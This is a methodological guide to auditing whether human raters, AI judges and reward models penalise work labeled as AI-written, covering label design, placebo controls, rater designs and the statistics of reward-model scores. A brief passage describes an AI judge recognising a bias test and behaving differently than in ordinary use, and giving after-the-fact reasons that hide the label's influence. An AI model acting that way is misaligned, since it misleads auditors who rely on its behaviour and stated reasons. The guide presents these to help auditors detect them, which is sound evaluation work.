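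Readers may also take a label about how something was made as a statement about whether it is true. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), while "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second experiment, the researchers separately varied whether the label said that AI had generated the image and whether it warned that the image could mislead people. The information about AI lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations on average, at least as much as the warning, which lowered it by 0.14.

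The gap between "AI-generated" and "manipulated" in those experiments is a reason not to treat labels as interchangeable. However, every image really was misleading, so the suspicion was justified, and people may read a label on a photograph differently from one on a paragraph about ice. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review of 47 studies, found mostly null or conditional effects of AI authorship on the credibility of news, and the results varied with the wording of the label and other factors.

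### From AI editing to AI authorship

Readers who see the label "AI-generated" have to guess how much the AI did. In their second experiment, in March 2024, Altay and Gilardi gave some of their 3,000 British and American participants a definition of the label. One group learned that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style. A second learned that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. Another group saw the label without a definition.

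The unexplained label lowered ratings by 0.10 points on the six-point scales compared with no label, and the label with the strongest definition lowered them by 0.08. The label had no detectable effect with either of the milder definitions. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assumed full automation unless told otherwise. AI use has grown a lot since then, so evaluators today may assume something else.

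It is safer to state what the AI did. These labels can be ordered by how much the AI contributed, from editing a person's text, to writing a draft for a person to revise, to writing alone. Leysen and colleagues made a six-level scale for research papers, ranging from no AI use to an AI author.

Small changes in a label's wording can have a large effect on ratings. Nahar and colleagues included the labels "human with AI assistance" and "AI with human assistance". Participants took the first to mean a person's ideas that AI had polished and the second to mean AI's ideas that a person had refined. Comments with a fallacy averaged 3.37 under the first label, about the same as under the plain human label, and 2.59 under the second, about the same as under the plain AI label. In this experiment, scores depended on who seemed to have had the ideas, and mentioning AI was not enough by itself to lower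 them.

A sentence saying that people take responsibility for the work must appear at every step of the ladder or at none. Otherwise a drop at one step may be a reaction to the missing sentence, a problem that Leysen and colleagues acknowledge for their AI-author statement. "The authors take responsibility" makes little sense when the only author is an AI, but "The school takes responsibility for this answer" works at every step. To measure how much responsibility matters, an auditor can include the sentence for a random half of the answers at each step.

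Using only one wording per step also makes it hard to draw conclusions about the step itself, because evaluators may be reacting to a particular phrase. The auditor can check whether the result depends on the phrasing by writing two or three versions of each label and assigning them at random.

### Blind, placebo and positive-control arms

A blind condition, with no label, helps show which label moved the scores, since comparing the AI and human labels alone can't. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, unlabeled comments with a fallacy averaged 2.40, slightly below the 2.53 under the AI label and far below the 3.35 under the human label. The attribution effect of −0.82 therefore came from leniency toward supposed humans, not harshness toward AI.

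Unlabeled work is a baseline only if evaluators haven't been led to guess its source. Altay and Gilardi told participants in their second experiment that any AI-generated headline would be labeled, which implied that unlabeled headlines were written by humans. Haverals and Martin followed the better practice of not mentioning AI anywhere in the task or instructions for their blind group.

A placebo label is an irrelevant line of about the same length and form as the real labels. It shows how much any added text changes the scores. Tapwal and colleagues' results show why audits need one, at least for small AI judges. Without labels, Gemma-2-9B chose one particular member of the pairs of paraphrases 540 times in 1,000. It chose that paraphrase all 1,000 times when the labels credited it to a language model and the other to an older program. That increase is weak evidence of a strong preference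 for language models, because the judge still chose the same paraphrase 800 times after the researchers reversed the labels, and 960 times when they replaced the labels with badges that carried no information. Another judge, Mistral-7B, chose it all 1,000 times under each of the three sets of labels.

Most of the change therefore came from the presence of a label, regardless of its wording. It is unclear why a meaningless badge would have this effect, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Still, an auditor who compared only the unlabeled and correctly labeled pairs would have wrongly attributed the change to the label's wording.

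A positive control is a label that the auditor expects to move scores. If it doesn't, the evaluators may not be reading the labels, and a null result for the AI label means little. People can miss labels just as software can. In one experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, 288 participants, nearly a third, failed a check on whether they remembered the task. Some of the people Wittenberg and colleagues surveyed admitted that they had at first overlooked the label.

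Altay and Gilardi marked some false headlines as false, which lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times the 0.17-point drop from the AI label. An audit with few raters could detect the larger effect and still miss the smaller one. A positive control therefore shows that evaluators respond to labels, but not that the audit is large enough to find a small effect.

### Labels for the 200 answers

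The labels below are for the running example. Every answer, including those in the blind condition, comes with its fact-check and the line "The school takes responsibility for this answer".

| Label | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| "Written by a human" | One half of the main matched pair. It names nobody, so fame plays no part. |
| "Written by an AI" | The other half. It has the same verb and form, and no model's reputation comes into it. |
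| "Written by an AI, edited by nobody" | If teachers already assume full automation, this should score the same as "Written by an AI". |
| "Written by an AI, edited by a human" | Shows whether human revision reduces a penalty. |
| "Written by a human, edited by an AI" | The smallest AI role on the ladder. |
| "Written by a human, edited by another human" | Shows what editing does to the score when no AI is involved. |
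| No label | Shows whether the AI label lowers scores or the human label raises them. |
| "Stored in a blue folder" | A placebo label. Any difference from no label is the effect of an added line. |
| "Stored in a green folder" | A second placebo label. Any difference from the blue folder shows how far an irrelevant word moves scores. Letters would be riskier than colors, because "folder A" could look like a grade. |
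| "Given 2 out of 7 by another teacher" | The positive control. It should lower the scores for both correctness and clarity. |

Ten versions of 200 answers make 2,000 presentations. An AI judge can score them all, several times if necessary. Teachers have less time, and spreading a small group across ten versions would leave too few scores for each version. With few teachers, the auditor should keep the main pair, the blind condition and the positive control, and leave the steps of the ladder for a later audit.

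## Showing the items to human raters and AI judges

Once the answers and labels are ready, the auditor decides which labels each rater will see. In a between-rater audit, each rater sees only one label, so one teacher scores only answers labeled "human" and another only answers labeled "AI". In a within-rater audit, every teacher scores some answers under each label. This choice affects how many teachers the audit needs and can change the attribution effect.

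### One label or both

Raters who see only one label have little reason to suspect a comparison. Just before the first comment, Nahar and colleagues told each labeled group who had supposedly written all 32 comments. The instructions for the human-label group did not mention AI.

The drawback is that some teachers are stricter than others, and chance can put more of the strict ones under one label. Suppose the average scores teachers give have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the auditor assigns 20 teachers to each label. Differences in strictness alone give the estimated attribution effect a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 0.25 points (0.8 × √(2/20)), however many answers each teacher scores. Reducing this to 0.10 would take 128 teachers per label.

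In a within-rater audit, each teacher grades answers under both labels, so a harsh teacher's strictness cancels out. The auditor makes the booklets in pairs. One booklet has ten answers under the AI label and ten others under the human label, and the other has the same 20 answers with the labels reversed. No booklet should contain the same answer twice, or both answers to one question, because teachers would compare them.

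Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*) ran six political survey experiments with 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether each person answered once or twice. In three of the experiments, people who answered twice saw both versions of a question, such as one about spending on "welfare" and one about "assistance to the poor". With samples of equal size, answering twice typically cut the standard error in half. A study that asked each person only once would need about four times as many people to be as precise.

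Answering twice also shrank the measured effects by about 20 percent on average. In a smaller set of experiments, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) had found no significant shrinkage (*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*). In the three experiments with two versions of a question, the shrinkage was 15 percent and not statistically significant, but it rose to 23 percent when Jordan and colleagues left out one unusual result. Putting more questions between the two answers didn't reduce the shrinkage.

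This is usually a good trade. If an effect of −0.50 shrinks to −0.40 while its standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.10, it moves from 2.5 to 4 standard errors away from zero. The audit is then more likely to detect the effect but will understate it. The gain in precision may be smaller for teachers, because they score different answers under the two labels, and those answers differ in quality.

### The Replicant Effect

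Seeing both labels can also enlarge an attribution effect, or even create one. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to read Airbnb profiles and rate from 0 to 100 how trustworthy the hosts seemed. People had written all the profiles. In the first experiment, one group believed the hosts had written all ten profiles. The other watched a short video of a mock AI system and believed it had written the same ten. Average trust was 66.64 in both groups.

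The researchers then told new participants that AI had written some of the profiles and the hosts had written the rest. The more strongly these participants suspected AI, the less they trusted the host. People might just have been blaming AI for profiles they already disliked, so a third experiment used 30 new profiles that earlier raters had found either AI-like or human-like. When participants believed that hosts had written everything, the AI-like profiles scored 71.1 and the human-like ones 69.3. Another group believed that the set was mixed and saw the label "generated profile" on the AI-like ones. In that group, the AI-like profiles scored about 68.7 and the human-like ones about 71.3.

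In experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, an AI label or a suspicion of AI lowered trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. They called this the Replicant Effect. They suggest that when every profile has the same source, people have no reason to use the source as a clue.

The evidence that labels matter only in a mixed set is weaker than the evidence that they matter in one at all. The researchers never randomly assigned people to an all-AI or a mixed set within the same experiment, so the contrast depends on comparing separate experiments. Nearly half of the swing in the third experiment also came from higher scores for the human-like profiles, although that rise was not statistically significant on its own. The participants took part in 2019 or earlier, when they had little experience of AI writing. More recently, Nahar and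 colleagues found a large gap on flawed comments even though each participant saw only one label.

An auditor should therefore choose the arrangement that resembles the setting under study. A teacher grading homework from unknown sources is in a mixed setting, while someone who reviews a chatbot's output all day is not. To measure both, the auditor can give each teacher a first block of answers under one label and a second block with both labels. The first block is a between-rater audit, and the second is a within-rater audit.

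The blind condition needs a separate group of teachers, because labels on some answers can change how people read the unlabeled ones. Mitrevska and colleagues cite earlier research in which warnings on some items made people find the items without warnings more credible.

### "Good for an AI"

When each teacher sees only one label, equal scores don't always mean equal opinions. A teacher grading only answers labeled as AI work may give a 6 to mean "good for an AI", while a colleague grading only answers labeled as human work gives a 6 to mean "good for a student". The scores match even if both teachers would rank the human work higher. Such a difference in standards could also explain the equal averages in the first Airbnb experiment.

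Describing each score in words makes such a shift less likely. On the correctness scale, a 7 could mean that every claim is correct and no step is missing, while a 4 could mean that one main claim is wrong. All the teachers can also practice on the same few unlabeled answers before they see any label.

The auditor can check whether teachers apply a different standard to each label by adding a question with a fixed unit, such as how many minutes it would take to correct the answer before giving it to a class. If the minutes differ between labels but the scores don't, the teachers are probably scoring the two labels on different scales. Teachers who see both labels are less likely to do this, but they can still change standards from one answer to the next.

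### Raters who guess the purpose

A demand effect occurs when participants work out what a study is testing and change their answers to help confirm it. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) looked for such effects by repeating five political science experiments in surveys of over 12,000 people and telling some participants, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. Among those not told, a third picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Telling people made correct guesses more common but did not make the experiments' effects larger.

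A 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis increased one effect by 14 percentage points among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, but made no detectable difference among people recruited through a survey company.

This is only partly reassuring for an AI-label audit. In their most pessimistic calculation, Mummolo and Peterson estimated that participants who guess a study's aim could inflate an effect by two or three percent of the response scale's range. They considered this important only in studies of very small effects, but AI-label effects can be that small. On a scale from 1 to 7, three percent of the range is 0.18 points, about as large as the drop from Altay and Gilardi's AI label.

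Mummolo and Peterson also distinguish demand effects from the wish to look good. A teacher who notices both labels may raise her scores for the AI-labeled work to avoid seeming prejudiced, even if she doesn't care what the auditor hopes to find, and this would hide a penalty. One of their five experiments used résumés with Black- and white-sounding names, but it can't show whether people hide a prejudice, because participants showed no racial gap even when nobody told them the purpose.

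An auditor can ask teachers at the end what they thought the study was about, and compare their early scores with their late ones. The auditor can also use Mummolo and Peterson's method and tell a random half of the teachers the purpose. If the attribution effect is much smaller in that half, teachers can correct themselves when they know the purpose, and some of those who guess it may be doing so.

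### Did the raters notice the label and believe it?

After the ratings, Nahar and colleagues asked participants which source condition they had been in, and 415 of the 505 chose correctly from five options. This shows that most participants noticed the label, but they could have remembered a label such as "Written by a human" without believing it.

People may also react to a label that doesn't fit. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. A brain response that researchers associate with re-evaluation was stronger for falsely labeled faces than for unlabeled ones.

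To measure belief, the auditor can ask teachers who they think wrote each answer and how sure they are. These questions should come after the last score, because guessing earlier may change the scores. In the third Airbnb experiment, the mixed set lowered the AI-like profiles' scores relative to the human-like ones by 5.0 points when participants guessed each profile's source before rating it, and by 3.1 points when they saw no labels and made no guesses.

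Dropping teachers who fail these checks can seriously bias the results. *A note on dropping experimental subjects who fail a manipulation check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows this problem with the practice, which is common in experiments. The label can influence who fails, so the teachers who remain under each label may no longer be comparable.

Suppose the label has no effect. Half of 200 teachers are strict and give an average score of 4, while the other half are lenient and give an average of 6. Random assignment puts 50 strict and 50 lenient teachers under each label, so both groups average 5. Everyone in the AI-label group passes the check. In the human-label group, 25 strict teachers fail because they thought the answers sounded like a chatbot's. If the auditor drops those 25, the human-label average rises to 5.33, and the auditor reports an attribution effect of −0.33 that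 doesn't exist.

The main analysis should therefore include every teacher and count the failures under each label. Attention checks are safer before teachers see a label, because the label can't affect who fails. Nahar and colleagues analyzed everyone first and then only the 415, and the difference on comments with a fallacy remained.

In their third experiment, Jakesch and colleagues kept the four people who failed a final label check, citing the danger of excluding people after random assignment. But they had already removed 115 of 323 participants under rules based partly on the ratings themselves, such as removing people whose average rating was unusually high or low, which is riskier than dropping the four would have been.

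### Consent and debriefing

An audit that puts both labels on every answer has to use some false ones, so teachers can't be told everything before they agree to take part. Jakesch and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues both had approval from a university ethics board and told participants the truth afterward. In the Airbnb study, Jakesch and colleagues told participants that they had been given incorrect information and that real hosts had written the profiles, and let them withdraw their data without penalty. Nahar and colleagues told participants that people had written all the comments with help from AI, regardless of the label.

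The consent form could warn teachers that some details about the 200 answers may be inaccurate and promise an explanation at the end. Teachers talk to each other, so the auditor should debrief those at a school only after all of them have finished. The scores should never count toward a real student's grade. Withdrawals, like exclusions, can unbalance the groups, so the auditor should report how many occurred under each label.

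A study that uses false labels doesn't also need a cover story about its purpose. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that hiding the hypothesis from survey participants may be unnecessary in many settings.

### Running an AI judge

An AI judge can score every answer under every label without remembering the other versions, provided that each call has a fresh context containing only the prompt for that call. If the judge scored 20 answers in one conversation, its early scores would remain in the context and might influence the later ones. The auditor should also switch off any memory feature and web search, which could reveal where an answer came from.

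Next, a script builds every prompt from one template in which only the label changes. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) puts a sentence about the source after each response, with the same form and punctuation in all conditions. The auditor can compare the finished prompts character by character to catch accidental differences, such as an extra blank line.

If the judge compares two texts, it should see each pair in both orders, because a text's place in the prompt can affect the judge's choice (position bias). Research cited by Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges tend to prefer the first text.

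Suppose a judge picks the first text 70 percent of the time, whatever the texts and labels. If the AI-labeled text always comes first, the judge will pick it in 70 percent of comparisons. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, it will pick the AI-labeled text 70 percent of the time in one order and 30 percent in the other, which averages to 50. Two orders and two ways of assigning the labels make four calls per pair.

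Averaging over both orders doesn't help with a judge that always picks the first text, because no label can change its choice. The auditor should therefore report how often the choice depends on the order. When the judge sees one answer at a time, order still matters in smaller ways. The label can come before or after the answer, and the prompt can ask about correctness or clarity first. The auditor can try each arrangement, as long as both versions of a matched pair use the same one.

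Each prompt also needs more than one run, because a judge may score the same answer differently under the same label, a variation called re-rating noise. Part of this noise comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero the model picks the most likely word, but the output of commercial systems can still vary a little. Nahar and colleagues used a temperature of zero and still ran every evaluation three times.

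Scores can change when the same answer is rated again, and this noise can look like an effect of the label. Suppose 60 of the 200 scores change when the auditor replaces the human label with the AI label. If 60 scores also change when the auditor reruns the human label, the number of changes is no evidence that the label matters. A consistent shift up or down under the AI label would be evidence. Rating each answer several times gives it a steadier score, but the analysis must not count the repeat ratings as extra answers.

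The auditor should record the exact model version, the temperature and the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model deliberates before it responds. The product's name may not identify the version, because companies sometimes update a model without renaming it. Running the calls in random order keeps a mid-audit update from affecting one label more than the other. The auditor should also save the dates, prompts and complete outputs.

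### Whether to ask for a review first

A judge can give a score immediately or write a review first. With a review, the label can also affect the score through the errors the judge lists, because the judge might look harder for errors in "AI" work and then lower the score for them. Nahar and colleagues' judges gave similar ratings under different labels even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but other judges may behave differently. The auditor should use the format people use with that judge in practice, and test the other format on a sample.

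The reviews are poor evidence about whether the label mattered. Marioriyad and colleagues had six models, including the now-old GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, choose the better of two responses and give a reason. The models tended to favor responses labeled as human over those labeled as coming from a language model, but rarely mentioned the source in more than 2 percent of their reasons. They also gave their reasons after choosing, so they may have made them up to justify the choice.

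### What the prompt gives away

A judge may read more into a prompt than the auditor intended. "Written by a human" above a school answer might suggest a child who needs encouragement, while "Written by an AI" might suggest a developer who wants to find a chatbot's faults. The auditor can reduce this guesswork by stating the same purpose in every prompt, such as choosing answers for a revision booklet.

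The prompt may also look like a test of bias. Ordinary requests to grade a school answer seldom include a separate line saying whether its author is human, and the training data of language models probably includes many descriptions of experiments that add one. A judge that recognizes the test might ignore the label during the audit but not in everyday use.

To check for this, the auditor can place the label among routine details, such as the date, the class and the question number, and see whether the attribution effect changes. The auditor can also show the judge the prompt in a separate call and ask what it is for. A correct guess would show that the purpose is easy to work out, but not that the judge worked it out while scoring.

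The auditor can also add the sentence "This is a test of bias against AI" to a random half of the prompts. If the attribution effect disappears in that half, the judge can correct itself when told the purpose, and suspicion may already be shrinking the effect in the other half. If there is no effect even without the sentence, this check can't distinguish a fair judge from a suspicious one, and the version with routine details is more informative. Where the judge's reasoning is visible, the auditor should search it for mentions of tests or bias. Finding none is only weak evidence that the judge suspected nothing, because judges rarely mention labels that affect their choices.

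### Failures to look for

| What goes wrong | How it shows in the data | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance puts stricter teachers under one label. | The result changes a lot without one or two teachers. | Have each teacher score under both labels, or recruit many more teachers. |
| Mixing the labels changes the effect. | The single-label block and the mixed block give different results. | Copy the real setting, or report both results. |
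| Teachers score AI answers against other AI answers. | Scores match, but estimated correction times differ. | Describe each score in words, and have everyone practice on the same unlabeled answers. |
| Teachers guess the aim and correct themselves. | The effect fades between the early and late answers. | Use one label per teacher, or analyze the single-label block separately. |
| Teachers miss the label or don't believe it. | Many fail the label check, or the positive control doesn't move scores. | Put the label on every answer, and test it on a few people first. |
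| Dropping teachers creates an effect. | Failures are more common under one label, and the effect changes when everyone is included. | Keep everyone in the main analysis, and test attention before showing a label. |
| Earlier answers influence the judge. | Scores depend on an answer's place in the conversation. | Start every call with a fresh context. |
| The judge favors a position. | Its choice changes when the texts trade places. | Show every pair in both orders. |
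| Re-rating noise looks like a label effect. | Just as many scores change on a rerun with the same label. | Run each prompt several times, and look for a consistent direction. |
| The model changes during the audit. | Scores jump on a particular date under every label. | Fix the model version, and run the calls in random order. |
| The judge recognizes the test. | The effect is larger when the label sits among routine details. | Make the prompt resemble an ordinary scoring task. |

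## Testing a reward model

A reward model's score of 3.2 for a response means little until the model has also scored another response to the same prompt, whereas a teacher's 6 has a place on a scale from 1 to 7. An auditor who overlooks this difference can run a careful matched-pair audit and get a meaningless result.

### From choices to scores

In the usual training data, raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores fit their choices. The standard formula connecting scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

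P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the reward difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Solving for the gap gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose raters compare two equally good answers, one labeled as human work and the other as AI work, and choose the human-labeled one 60 percent of the time. The implied reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the attribution effect is −0.41.

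Training pushes the model toward this gap because it penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the raters' choices. If p is the probability the model gives to the answer labeled as human work, the average penalty is −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.6. A model that ignored the label would predict 50 percent and have an average penalty of 0.693 instead of 0.673. The improvement is small, but a model can learn to use the label over thousands of comparisons.

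### How a penalty could get into the scores

Suppose the AI label adds an amount a to a response's score, where a may be negative. If both responses in a comparison carry the label, their reward difference is

(quality of A + a) − (quality of B + a) = quality of A − quality of B

A reward model can't learn a penalty for AI-attributed work from comparisons in which every response has the same label, because the label's effect cancels out. Some preference data has this form. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses two datasets, and in one of them people chose among four responses from the same language model.

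But the amount a may not be zero to begin with. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from a huge collection of text, which probably includes many opinions about AI writing. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that ten open reward models favored different values depending on the language model underneath. The differences persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. They didn't test authorship labels, but a reward model could inherit an attitude toward those in the same way.

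A reward model can learn to penalize work labeled as AI directly from comparisons between human and AI work, even if no rater is prejudiced. If the human answers in the training data are usually better, the label predicts which answer will win, and the model can learn to rely on the label.

Something similar may happen without labels. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written passages, each paired with a version that a professional writer had improved. Their three smaller models chose the human text in at least 99.5 percent of 1,120 comparisons between human and AI writing. Experts had preferred the human text in these comparisons, so the models' choices were correct. But a commercial AI detector, which does not judge quality, also picked out the human text in every pair.

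Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, later tested a model from that project on choosing the best of four stories, most of them written by AI. The model was right 24 percent of the time, no better than guessing. This is what one would expect if it had learned to recognize human writing more than good writing, though choosing stories is a different task from comparing short passages. Xia and colleagues also found that training directly on comparisons between human and AI stories worked poorly, partly because surface differences made the two easy to tell apart.

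Style can therefore have the same effect as a label. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained reward models on choices among responses from 21 language models. The reward models never received the language models' names, but the identity of the language model that wrote a response was among the strongest predictors of how well the reward models matched people's choices. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found biases toward the styles of particular models in five high-quality reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a slight bias in reward models toward text from the language model they were built on. If raters mark down writing that sounds like AI, a reward model could learn to do the same.

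Raters could also like that style, and a reward model can exaggerate that preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined five features common in AI text, including length, jargon and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

The evidence on unlabeled text is mixed. In *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024), an ordinary reward model scored a randomly chosen GPT-4 story above a randomly chosen human one 92.8 percent of the time. The average over stories, news and biomedical text was 79.0 percent. Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models were worse at identifying the preferred story when a person had written it and AI had written its rivals. But in the tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the general-purpose reward model Skywork-8B chose the human text in 90.3 percent of the same 1,120 comparisons.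 The texts in all these comparisons differed in quality as well as source, so none of the figures is an attribution effect.

### Why the label can't simply go in the prompt

An auditor can test an AI judge by writing "The following answer was written by an AI" in the prompt and comparing the score with the one under a human label. The same test is misleading with a reward model, because changing the label changes the prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

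Suppose a reward model scores two answers 2.1 and 1.3 when the prompt says an AI wrote them, and 3.1 and 2.3 when it says a human did. The apparent one-point penalty for AI is an accident of training, because another reward model could add 1 to every score under the AI prompt, fit the training comparisons exactly as well, and show no penalty.

One repair is to attach the label to the response. If x is the prompt and y is the answer, the attribution effect is

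d = r(x, "Written by an AI" + y) − r(x, "Written by a human" + y)

Both scores now belong to the same prompt, so any constant cancels out.

The other repair leaves the label in the prompt and compares the gap between two responses under each label. The two responses could be a correct answer and the same answer with a planted error. If the correct version scores 1.5 points higher under the AI label and 0.9 points higher under the human label, the error lowers the score by 0.6 points more when the prompt attributes the work to AI. This comparison can reveal stricter treatment of AI's mistakes, but it can't detect a penalty that lowers both versions equally. To detect that penalty, the auditor needs to attach the label to the response.

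Some reward models produce scores that can be compared across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory requires raters to compare responses to the same prompt, and comparisons across prompts would help determine the constants. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained some of their models on quality scores between 1 and 10, which also puts the models' outputs on a common scale. If the developer hasn't published how the model was trained, the auditor should assume that raw scores from different prompts aren't comparable.

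### Scoring the 200 answers

In the running example, the prompt is the science question, and the response contains the label, the answer, its fact-check and the line about the school's responsibility. A computer can score all 2,000 labeled versions quickly.

An ordinary reward model returns one number for each answer, so the auditor can't ask it to score correctness and clarity separately. The definition of a double standard therefore has to change: "The reward model will score 200 answers, each with a complete fact-check, and any average difference between the AI label and the human label would be unjustified." The auditor can still calculate the attribution effect separately for answers with a planted factual error, those with a scrambled explanation and the unaltered ones.

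A reward model gives the same input almost exactly the same score every time, so re-rating noise is rarely a concern. Small changes to the text are a bigger problem. *reWordBench* (2025) found that minor changes that should not affect which response is better easily distorted the judgments of leading reward models.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports an odder example in Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on a leading test of reward models. In one batch of responses to questions about politics, putting three spaces between words instead of one raised the average score by 0.41. That equals the score gap implied when raters choose the version labeled human 60 percent of the time.

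The audit therefore needs the placebo labels. If changing "Stored in a blue folder" to "Stored in a green folder" moves the average score by 0.3 points, an attribution effect of −0.41 is weak evidence that authorship matters. The auditor should also vary the wording and position of the labels, as when testing an AI judge.

Style needs a different method because the auditor can't remove it from an answer as cleanly as a label. A language model can rewrite an AI-sounding answer to sound human, but the rewriting may change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. The language model turns the human-sounding version back into an AI-sounding one, and the auditor compares the two rewrites. Because both are rewrites, the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel. The auditor should report the resulting style effect separately from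 the attribution effect.

### Labels that say who is speaking

No published experiment appears to have given a reward model identical responses labeled once as human work and once as AI work, so it is unknown whether reward models have an attribution effect. Experiments on prompted AI judges can't answer this question, because a judge follows written instructions while a reward model's scores come from training on comparisons.

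The closest experiment concerns race and gender. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of responses. They trained one reward model on answers from a legal advice forum, using readers' upvotes to decide which of two answers was better. Without any added statement, the model agreed with the upvotes 79 percent of the time.

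The first test paired each answer with an identical copy that began with a statement, and counted how often the reward model chose the copy with the statement. The second test paired two different answers, added the statement only to the worse one, and measured how far the reward model's agreement with the upvotes fell.

| Statement added | Chosen over the identical answer without it | Fall in agreement when added to the worse answer |
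|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | 98.8% | 18.0 points |
| "I am a man." | 93.0% | 3.7 points |
| "I am black." | 99.4% | 15.2 points |
| "I am hispanic." | 94.7% | 11.6 points |
| "I am white." | 90.6% | 4.7 points |

Answers with any of the statements beat the bare answer at least nine times in ten, so much of the effect may come from having a personal introduction of any kind. An auditor who tested only "I am a woman." against a bare answer could easily mistake this effect for a preference for women. Comparing the woman's version directly with the man's is more informative, and the woman's version won in about 90 percent of cases.

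The table also shows that a high win rate doesn't imply a large effect. "I am a man." won 93.0 percent of the time but seldom made a worse answer beat a better one. A reward model that added only 0.01 to every answer with a certain label would score the labeled answer higher in every matched pair. The log-odds formula applies to how often raters choose each response, so using it on these win rates would greatly overstate the reward gap. An audit of AI labels should report the average reward gap and how often the label makes a worse answer outscore a better one.

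The direction of the bias depended on the training data. In reward models trained on answers from four forums, adding "I am a woman." raised scores the most, and answers with no such statement scored lowest. In models trained on machine-written responses from the AI company Anthropic, answers with no such statement scored highest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a human introduction looks unnatural in those responses. "Written by a human" might likewise raise scores in one reward model and lower them in another, so auditors can't infer much about other models from an audit of one.

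Kumar and colleagues also asked the underlying language models to choose between the responses before any preference training. The models had different preferences at first, but after training on the forum data they all favored similar statements. This suggests that the preference data was the main source of the bias. Christian and colleagues, however, found that the underlying model had a lasting influence. The two studies measured different things, and an attribution effect could come from either the preference data or the underlying model.

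Kumar and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by adding copies of the training comparisons that had randomly chosen statements but kept the original preferences. Agreement with the upvotes barely fell. A developer could do the same with authorship labels, but this would teach the model that authorship never matters. That would be wrong where the label is evidence about facts nobody has checked.

Wang and colleagues came closer to the subject of AI authorship. They used language models to propose features that a reward model might wrongly favor, and to make small edits that added or removed each feature. They measured bias as the average difference in reward between the two versions, which is also how an attribution effect is calculated. On questions about political opinions, one feature they found was opening with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias".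 In a validation test, Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to responses with this opening, while an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred those without it.

This result is tentative, because only 10 of the 17 features in the final test were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The sentence also both identifies the speaker as an AI and promises objectivity. An auditor could separate these effects by comparing it with "I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias" and with the same sentence beginning "As a teacher". Even a confirmed bonus for "As an AI" might not carry over to "Written by an AI", since a chatbot that calls itself an AI tells the reader nothing new about who wrote the response.

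## Calculating the effect and its uncertainty

Suppose an AI judge has scored the clarity of all 200 answers, once under each label. The scores average 5.2 under the human label and 4.9 under the AI label, so the attribution effect is −0.30. Another set of 200 answers would have given a slightly different effect, and the auditor needs to know how much it could vary.

### From 200 differences to an interval

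Some of the 200 differences between the paired scores are positive and many are zero, and their standard deviation is 1.2. The standard error of their average is

SE = s / √n = 1.2 / √200 ≈ 0.085

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of answers. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about −0.47 to −0.13. If the auditor repeated the audit many times with fresh answers, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true average effect. This one excludes zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

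Pairing makes the estimate much more precise because the quality of each answer cancels in the paired differences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing paired differences for the same reason when two language models answer the same test questions. If the audit's scores under each label have a standard deviation of 1.5, an auditor who treated the two sets of scores as coming from unrelated answers would get a standard error of √(1.5²/200 + 1.5²/200) = 0.15 and an interval from −0.59 to −0.01.

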